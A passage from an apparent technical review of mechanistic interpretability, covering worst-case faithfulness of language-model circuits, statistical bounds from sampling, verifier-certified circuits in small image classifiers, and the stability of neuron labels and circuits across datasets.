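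Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published account of the name circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them should make no difference. The task also doesn't require that information. This is a reasonable challenge to the account, but the results for the original pairing support the objection, since the average divergence fell by a factor of almost 9 for names, 26 for years and 3 for docstrings.

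The objection is much weaker for the worst cases. The largest divergence for names was still 15 times the average, and the failures concerned the task itself. In one prompt, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the garden and Rachel gives someone a kiss. The model predicted Brandon, but the circuit confidently predicted Rachel. Eight of the ten worst prompts mentioned a kiss, a necklace or a ring. In the docstring task, the circuit's wrong answers were usually parameters of the function, but not the next one.

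The year circuit made no comparable mistake. For sanctions that began in 1520, the model's top choices were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22, all of which are valid. The circuit seems to reproduce the model's comparison of years but not its preference for round numbers. This difference does not affect a score based only on whether the years are valid.

### How far sampling can go

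A percentile bound like the earlier one from 1,282 draws needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Let $x_p$ be the true percentile, so that each draw falls below it with probability $p$. With a margin $\epsilon$, the researcher sorts $n$ draws and reports the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$. This estimate, $\hat{x}_p$, is too low only if at least $k$ draws fall below $x_p$. Therefore

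$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p\ge x_p)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\le k-1\big).$$

With 1,282 draws, about 1,218 should fall below the true 95th percentile. If the margin is one percentage point, the researcher reports the 1,231st smallest error. The chance that 1,231 or more draws fall below the true percentile is about 5%, so the researcher can be about 95% confident that the reported error is at least as large as the true percentile.

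A wider margin needs fewer draws. With a margin of four percentage points, 59 draws are enough, and the researcher reports the largest error among them. The largest error in a sample is therefore a good upper bound on a percentile, but not on every error. After a million independent draws, a researcher could be 95% confident that at most about three pairs in a million have a larger error than any seen, but those errors could be any size. Proofs over continuous regions of inputs avoid this problem because they also cover inputs that nobody has drawn.

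The million pairs in the free-pairing test were not independent either, since each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them. Suppose one corrupted prompt in 2,000 causes a disaster. A sample of 1,000 corrupted prompts will contain none of these about 61% of the time, and pairing the sample with more clean prompts doesn't help. A million independent pairs would include around 500 disasters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating the free-pairing test as only 1,000 independent draws. This gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of one point, and 93% for the 99th percentile with a margin of half a point. They drew the million pairs for the original-pairing test independently, which allows much tighter bounds.

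### Scores that change with the patching method

All these errors depend on a particular way of patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-tested the name circuit, which originally scored 87%, with other reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favours the wrong name.

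One choice is whether to patch a component's whole output or only the connections that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by patching whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues patched connections, at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Patching at every position lowered the scores, as did using activations from another prompt instead of averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in their copying circuits, where keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of just the selected ones, can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

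Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method produced substantially higher scores for the name circuit too.

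Some of these choices change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the connection when the patch comes from another prompt, but it does when the patch is zeros, which erase the positions. Neither answer is wrong, because the right patch depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. For the name task, zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages if it should explain only which name the model picks. A worst-case claim about a circuit has to specify which kind of patch it uses, or two researchers could prove contradictory results about the same components.

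Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting both average and worst-case performance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that these extreme values are mostly harmless, because the score divides the circuit's effect by the model's. If a change of prompt shifts the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit's score is 2,100%, although the two shifts differ by only 0.20. In its experiments, the model's effect was usually very small on prompts with extreme scores, and the difference between the two effects tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

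This is a good reason not to measure worst-case error by the maximum of a ratio. But it doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because KL divergence doesn't involve that division and the circuit really did choose the wrong person.

### Re-tests and attempts at repair

Geng and colleagues tested the same three circuits on 100 new prompts per task, each paired with three corrupted prompts. The name circuit matched the model's answer 99% of the time, and the year circuit gave a valid year 99.67% of the time. The docstring circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time. Circuits found by automated searches limited to 24 connections, the same number as in the docstring circuit, averaged between 28% and 37%, so the docstring circuit may be too small.

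The result for names is compatible with the earlier failures. If one prompt in a thousand breaks the circuit, a test on 100 prompts will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The measure is also easier to satisfy, since it depends only on the top answer. The model's own accuracy also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that the right name was the model's top prediction among all tokens only 79.7% of the time.

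The obvious fix is to add whatever a circuit lacks on its worst prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose building their worst-case scores into automated circuit searches, which might also improve average performance. Geng and colleagues provide some evidence about what to add. In 100 cases where the usual score ranked the worse of two circuits higher, they restored some of the signals that patching had replaced. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component. A circuit may therefore need a few supporting inputs that don't perform the task themselves.

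Adding components works less well if the model solves different versions of a task in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built variants of four tasks, such as name prompts with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on a related variant. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of name variants transferred in only one direction, and the seventh transferred in neither.

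A high average score can hide this. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the circuits found for each task alone, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms instead of finding a shared one.

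Their proposed fix is to group prompts by the connections that matter most for each, then find a circuit for every group. The groups are hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, and they still need testing. A claim about one group's circuit is narrower, but it is more likely to hold on every prompt in that group.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* is more pessimistic. It found that different sentence templates activated different circuits in all three tasks it examined, including the name and year tasks. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, it argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Training models with fewer nonzero weights, which makes circuits smaller, did not clearly solve the problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that different circuits can sometimes perform the same computation, so structural differences alone don't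 prove that a complete circuit is unattainable. The failed transfers are stronger evidence because they concern what the circuits do. They also mean that a guarantee for "the name task" would have to specify which sentences the task includes.

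## Circuits in image classifiers certified by a verifier

Stating exactly which inputs a claim covers is easier when the inputs are images. A researcher can take one photograph and include every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, a region called a ball. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in four small vision networks and to prove that each circuit's output stays close to its model's output throughout such balls.

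### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output. It tries either to prove that no input in the region produces such an output or to find one that does.

The usual method is to work out a range for the values in each layer. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that helps to show the difficulty. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

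$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x,$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The first two terms cancel, so the output is $x$ and never exceeds 1. But a crude verifier that tracks only the range of each term sees three numbers between 0 and 1, and concludes that the output lies between −1 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.6. Splitting the region in half solves the problem. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of 1 on the lower half and 1.5 on the upper half.

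The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, gets much tighter bounds by combining splitting with linear formulas for how each value depends on the input. Some problems still need a very large number of splits, so Hadad and colleagues limited splitting to 45 seconds for most queries.

### Two guarantees and a stacked network

Let $C(z,a)$ be the circuit's output on input $z$ when the components outside the circuit have the values $a$. The first guarantee, *input robustness*, fixes the patch and varies the input:

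$$|C(z,0)-M(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is a set of balls around chosen images, and the patch is zeros. The second guarantee, *patching robustness*, fixes the image $x$ and varies the patch:

$$|C(x,h(z))-M(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{Z}',$$

where $h(z)$ contains the values that the outside components take when the model processes $z$. This replaces an arbitrary choice of patch with every patch that some input in $\mathcal{Z}'$ can produce.

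Verifiers normally check one network at a time, but both guarantees compare two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore place a copy of the circuit beside the model and treat the pair as a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. Bounding the halves separately could overestimate this difference, because the verifier would have to allow for the model's highest output on one image and the circuit's lowest output on another.

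For patching robustness, the full model runs on one image, $z$, and the circuit half runs on another, $x$. Extra wiring copies the full model's activations into the circuit half. A three-branch version checks both guarantees at once.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole model, which trivially satisfies the guarantee. It then works backwards from the last layer, one component at a time, and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds without it. If the verifier runs out of time, the component stays, so timeouts can make a circuit larger than necessary but can't invalidate its certificate.

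### Why the search can get stuck

Removing components one at a time can miss a much smaller circuit. In the toy network, replacing any one of the three terms with zero changes the output to either 0 or $2x$, so the search keeps all three. But removing both ReLU terms together leaves $x$, which is correct. The search misses this circuit because adding a component to a good circuit can break it, as adding one ReLU term to $x$ does.

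Hadad and colleagues prove that covering inputs and patches together can prevent this. Suppose a circuit passes for every input in $\mathcal{Z}$ and every patch from $\mathcal{Z}'$, and $\mathcal{Z}'$ contains $\mathcal{Z}$. A component added to the circuit computes its value from the real input instead of receiving a patch, but that value was already among the possible patches, so the verifier has covered the case. Adding components can therefore never make a valid circuit invalid, so a single pass of the search ends with a circuit that contains no smaller valid one.

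The proof also requires that patch values that are possible separately be possible together. If one input gives a component the value 0.2 and another input gives a second component the value 0.9, some input in the region must give both values at once. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy this condition exactly, because their components respond to the same image. Even the toy network violates it, since its two ReLU terms are always equal. The experiments took all the patched values from one input at a time, so nothing enforced the condition.

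A circuit that contains no smaller valid one may still not be the smallest in the model, because a different, smaller set of components might do the same job. To check, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal from the full model breaks the guarantee. Under the same conditions, every valid circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. They computed this limit for 50 images of handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three components, and some of the circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched it. However, each image took thousands of queries even though the network had only 34 neurons.

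### Results for changes to the input

Three of the four networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and, in the other three, filters that each detect a small visual pattern anywhere in the image. Hadad and colleagues built one circuit for each batch of three test images on which the model did well, using at least 100 batches per network. For the classifiers, all three images in a batch came from the same class.

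They compared the certified search with an ordinary one that checked agreement only on the three images. The verifier then tested whether the circuits from the ordinary search were robust in the balls around those images.

| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Size, ordinary → certified | Seconds, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 0.23 → 2,971 |
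| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 0.31 → 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 0.11 → 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 0.01 → 180 |

All the certified circuits were robust because the search enforced that property. The guarantee added between one and three components on average, so the circuits were nearly as simple as ordinary ones. But a certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find, roughly 13,000 times as long as an ordinary one, and its guarantee covered only three photographs and images close to them.

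The way the search works may explain part of the ordinary circuits' low robustness. The search keeps removing components while the error stays within the tolerance, so it tends to stop with an error just under the limit. A tiny change to the image can then push the error over. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ball around each sign allowed changes of about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and 72% of the circuits still failed. Running the ordinary search with a stricter tolerance and testing the resulting circuits against the original one would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include it.

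The share of circuits that count as robust also depends on how error is measured. The main experiments compared only the raw score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for photographs and digits and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could meet this standard and still choose a different class, because the other scores were free to change. On the digits, 19.2% of ordinary circuits were robust by this measure. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the winning class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% were robust. When they required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the model's, 6% were.

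Larger balls make the certified circuits less useful as explanations because the circuits include more of the network. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains almost nothing, even if its guarantee is perfect. With $\epsilon=0.05$ instead of 0.01, the digit circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the ordinary circuits were robust. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit.

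### Results for changes to the patch

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the certified circuits with ones found by patching in zeros or average activations.

| Network | Robust, zeros | Robust, averages | Size: zeros, averages, certified | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 |
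| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 |

The CIFAR-10 percentages leave out the 31% of batches in which a robustness check timed out, so the true figure for zeros could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

The certified digit circuits were smaller than the others, even though certification is a stricter standard. This is probably because their patches came from images very close to the original, so the components outside the circuit kept almost their normal values. If the region shrinks to a single image, patching changes nothing and even an empty circuit passes. An empty circuit did pass once, in the experiment that combined both guarantees. When the patching region for digits grew from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2. A patching certificate is therefore informative only if the region is large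 enough for patching to disturb the rest of the model. The name task was a much harder test in this respect, since its patches came from prompts with different names.

### Changes that a pixel ball misses

A certificate for the balls around three images does not apply to a fourth photograph of the same kind of object. It also takes the three images as given. Guaranteeing that a circuit will survive a change of examples requires other methods, as does proving claims about accuracy on a whole task.

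A pixel ball also doesn't resemble most of the changes that a deployed system will meet. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by a large amount, while every image in the ball looks almost identical to the original. The extra components in a certified circuit may therefore be there to handle artificial noise. For one bird photograph, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the ordinary circuit lacked, and this filter responded strongly to the area where an adversarial perturbation was concentrated. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the filter stabilises the circuit, but they present this only as an illustration.

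Verifiers can handle other regions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a test problem that joins a digit classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a digit. The verifier searches over the second network's settings instead of individual pixels, so the guarantee depends on how well that network imitates real slanting. Another problem covers camera movements, but only of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. It also lets each pixel vary separately between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so it includes images that no camera position would produce.

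### Small balls in language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which certifies claims about individual attention heads, such as which earlier token a head attends to most. Since text has no pixels to vary, the method varies the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

Their method gets tighter bounds by using the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the first two to both be 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3, and the first token always gets the most weight.

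Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified as detecting the repeated name. On 60 unaltered prompts, the first head behaved as described every time and the second did so 36 times. Within the smallest ball, the first head's certificate held on all 60 prompts, but the second's held on only one.

A different pair of heads passed on all 60, but a stable head is not necessarily important. In a toy model with two heads, the more stable one had almost no effect. Removing it left the model more accurate under attack than removing the other head, whose attention moved with the input as the task required.

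The balls are also very small. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 cover 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, and the smallest ball in the test of the two heads had a radius of 0.0005, so these certificates don't cover changing even one word. Zhang and colleagues built a much larger region from five paraphrases of a sentence, using a tiny language model. Within that region, they could certify which token a head attends to most in no more than 57% of the cases they checked for either head.

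Results beyond the first layer are weaker still, because they rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and then multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is good evidence but not a proof. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. An adversarial search failed to break 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may well be stable.

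### Hard problems and better verifiers

Finding circuits is slow partly because the problem itself is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. A typical version is to find at most $u$ neurons that reproduce the model's output on one input. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions even a good approximation is hard to compute.

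Some versions of the problem are harder than NP, including those that ask whether a circuit exists that agrees with the model on every input. A certified search is difficult because there are exponentially many possible circuits, and checking even one of them over a continuous region is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Hadad and colleagues reduce the number of circuits to check by removing components one at a time and accepting a weaker form of minimality, but every step still requires one of these NP-hard checks.

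These results concern the worst case, and practical problems may be easier. For example, solvers often handle the blocking-set calculation well, although it is NP-complete in general. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about real interpretability problems to assume they are easy, and that failures of existing methods suggest they are not. They also show that the more modest goal of finding a circuit with at least one necessary component is tractable. A binary search does this in about seven checks for 72 components, though the circuit may contain many unnecessary ones.

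Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they argue that the tools are improving quickly and that certified circuits will scale with them. The competition results support the claim about the tools. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won, solving 94% of the problems in the main track, and Vibecheck came second with 92%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, so progress may speed up further. A new standard format can also describe properties that involve several networks, which should make it easier to compare a circuit with its model.

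Progress towards language models is much less clear. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small, but its 18 problems include some in which only a single pixel changes. The two networks in the dedicated 2023 transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has about 1,600 times as many. The benchmark also replaces one standard transformer operation to make verification easier.

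Verification can be slow even for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 checks on such classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of the checks on one network. A circuit search needs a separate check for every component it tries to remove, and each check runs on a stacked network that is larger than the original model.

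Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Some errors come from bugs, and others can arise because computers round numbers while the proofs often assume exact arithmetic. The organisers want verifiers to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check whenever they report that a property is true.

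## Neuron labels and circuits that must survive a change of examples

Two researchers studying the same model would probably choose different examples and might reach different explanations. This problem affects both circuits and neuron labels, a simpler kind of explanation that names the concept a single neuron detects.

### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, researchers run the model on a *probing dataset*, a collection of inputs whose concepts are already known. They look for the concept whose presence best matches the neuron's activity. If the neuron is active on photographs of dogs and inactive on most others, its label is "dog".

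Network Dissection, a method for image models, measures how closely the image regions where a neuron is active match those where a concept is present. Its score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used this method to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier, once with each of two probing datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. About half the neurons received very different labels (60 by one count in the paper, 69 by another). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's usual threshold for both labels, so few of these cases can be explained by neurons responding to several concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the datasets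 are too different. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in an early language model. They looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, questions from Quora suggested a concept like "the meaning of a song". Wikipedia passages suggested historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each pattern was consistent, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it.

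Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activations, and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activations and that neighbouring sentences tend to be alike, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

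### Labelling as learning in reverse

Ordinary training searches through many models for one that matches human labels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuron labelling does roughly the reverse, by searching through many human labels for one that matches a neuron. This lets them use the theory of how well a model fitted to a sample will do on new data.

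Let $f(x)=1$ when the neuron is active and $c(x)=1$ when a concept is present. The simplest measure of similarity is accuracy, the probability that $f(x)=c(x)$. Write $s(c)$ for its true value and $\hat{s}(c)$ for its value on $n$ probing inputs. For a single concept, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap between them. Dividing the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among $N$ candidate concepts gives a bound that holds for all of them at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

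$$\max_c|\hat{s}(c)-s(c)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound assumes a finite list of candidates and inputs drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 0.023. The label with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the truly best candidate, because each measurement could be off by 2.3 points.

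However, a label can have high accuracy and still be almost useless. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in one image in 1,000. The neuron is active and the concept present in 0.09% of images, and both are absent in 94.99%, so the accuracy is 95.08%. A label that applied to no images would score 95%. By this bound, guaranteeing that the real concept is chosen over this empty label would take about 33 million images. The IoU, counted over whole images, is only 0.018, because the neuron is usually active without the concept.

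IoU is less misleading here, but it is harder to estimate. It counts only images where the neuron is active or the concept is present, about 501 of the 10,000, so the bound widens from 0.023 to about 0.10, more than five times the IoU.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. If the concept appears in a fraction $\rho$ of the images, the AUROC bound uses $\rho(1-\rho)n$ in place of $n$, which is about 10 here. The bound is then 0.73, which is too loose to be useful because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

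In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest for both common and rare concepts. They suggest that researchers consider convergence when choosing a measure, but this would favour accuracy for rare concepts, where it is the least informative measure.

The bound also doesn't determine whether neuron 239 detects pool tables or horses, because, like the percentile bounds on circuit error, it holds with high probability under a single distribution. ADE20k and Pascal come from different distributions, and with enough images each label could be the best one for its own distribution.

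### A set of labels instead of one

A neuron's label may also change when the distribution stays the same but the sample changes. Yan and colleagues measure this with a bootstrap, which creates new datasets by sampling from the original one with replacement. They label the neuron on 100 such datasets and count how often each label is chosen. They then add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

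They tried this with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which scores labels using a separate model of images and text. The table shows how often a neuron received its most frequent label and how many labels it took to cover 90% of runs, averaged over neurons.

| Image classifier | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79%, 2.1 labels | 67%, 3.1 labels |
| ViT-B/16 | 91%, 1.3 labels | 51%, 5.9 labels |
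| ConvNeXt-Base | 28%, 7.0 labels | 54%, 5.6 labels |

Yan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is among the candidates and its true similarity exceeds every rival's by some margin. With accuracy as the similarity measure and the same numbers as before, a margin of 5 points means each run has at most a 0.7% chance of choosing the wrong label. The stated coverage of a set that accounts for 95 runs is then 99.9%. With a margin of 4 points, the limit on each run's error rises to 67%, and the guaranteed coverage falls to almost zero. Many labels are probably less than 4 points apart. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" when it used probing datasets of different sizes.

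The formula also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original dataset. If that dataset is misleading, most of the runs will be wrong together, so the true coverage can be lower than stated. The counts are still a useful warning and quick to compute. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs took only about 30% longer than one, because the model processed each image only once.

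### Circuits found again on new samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied the same test to circuits. They resampled the prompts for three language tasks 100 times and repeated the circuit search on three models. The overlap between two circuits (the connections they share, divided by the connections in either) averaged 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

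The results vary partly because a connection's importance depends on the prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated this importance exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used a fast approximation, as many searches do, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Better scoring can reduce this problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a method that tracks how each activation changes as the input gradually moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Circuits found this way on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those from the leading method. But the samples in each comparison used the same sentence template, so the circuits may still change when the sentences are rephrased. In a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, circuits for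 some pairs of templates shared almost no connections.

Méloux and colleagues found higher average overlap after paraphrasing (0.80) than after resampling, but they did not paraphrase the verb task, so the two averages cover different tasks.

### Certifying a circuit against edits to its dataset

The bootstrap tests only some of the ways a dataset could change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that covers every small set of edits. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and the replacement can be deliberately misleading.

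Their method works with any circuit search. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs, and excludes it if the search omits it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs. Otherwise the method *abstains*, which also keeps the component out of the circuit. Since the true fractions are estimated from 1,000 runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

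For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs the method deletes that photograph anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. It can change the result in at most 40% of runs, so a component that had more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits could affect 64% of runs and overturn the majority. In general, the number of edits a component can survive is

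$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor,$$

which is 1 in this case, for datasets of 50 photographs.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by these edits, but the proof establishes a weaker claim. A component whose vote falls from 96% to 56% keeps its majority but no longer passes the 95% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited dataset could produce a smaller circuit.

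For language tasks with 100 prompts, the certificates cover between 8 and 59 edits. The larger numbers come from deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. A component then can't reach even 85% of the votes unless the search also selects it in runs with no prompts. The larger certificates therefore need more justification than the ones for 8 or 9 edits, where nearly every run has some prompts.

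The guarantee for circuits is worst-case over edits to a dataset, whereas the bound for neuron labels holds with high probability for one distribution. Neither limits the error on an arbitrary new input. For example, a component can stay in a circuit after any single photograph in the dataset is replaced, but the circuit can still fail on a new photograph.

### What the accuracy gains measure

The February 2026 version of *Certified Circuits* reported up to 91% higher accuracy with up to 45% fewer neurons. A later version reports up to 56% higher accuracy and circuits up to 80% smaller, but these two maximums come from different experiments. Both versions compare certified circuits with circuits found by the same search without certification. The percentages are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 94% counts as a gain of 56%.

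The table gives the later results for ResNet-101, an image classifier. The researchers found a circuit for each of 100 classes using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the circuits on those photographs and on more unusual images. Each accuracy is for the circuit size that worked best.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Components kept, ordinary → certified |
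|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| Unusual settings, poses or weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |

The gains were not universal. On a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed in accuracy by at most about 2 points. In GPT-2 small, both reached 100% on ordinary prompts, but the certified circuits used 38% to 75% fewer connections.

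More importantly, this accuracy does not measure how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100% on digital watches. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The ordinary circuits must have disagreed with the model on at least 53%. Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept itself. They may be right, but a circuit that classifies these images correctly does not explain why the model gets them wrong.

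### Can a stable explanation be wrong?

A method that labelled every neuron "object" would be perfectly stable, and more realistic mistakes can be stable too. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If the markings and the cloudy areas always appear together in the probing dataset, they will also appear together in every resample, so the wrong label could be chosen in all 100 runs.

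Removing unstable components can also make an explanation less faithful. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept neurons that responded to watch faces and abstained on many that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the hand and wrist neurons as spurious. But if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, an accurate explanation has to include them, particularly if its purpose is to find such shortcuts.

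Instability also does not prove that an explanation is wrong. Méloux and colleagues distinguish noise, which more data could reduce, from cases where several circuits fit the evidence equally well no matter how much data there is. Suppose either of two components can do a job, and the search picks each in half of the runs. Each circuit may be faithful, yet certification would abstain on both components, and the certified circuit could not do the job.

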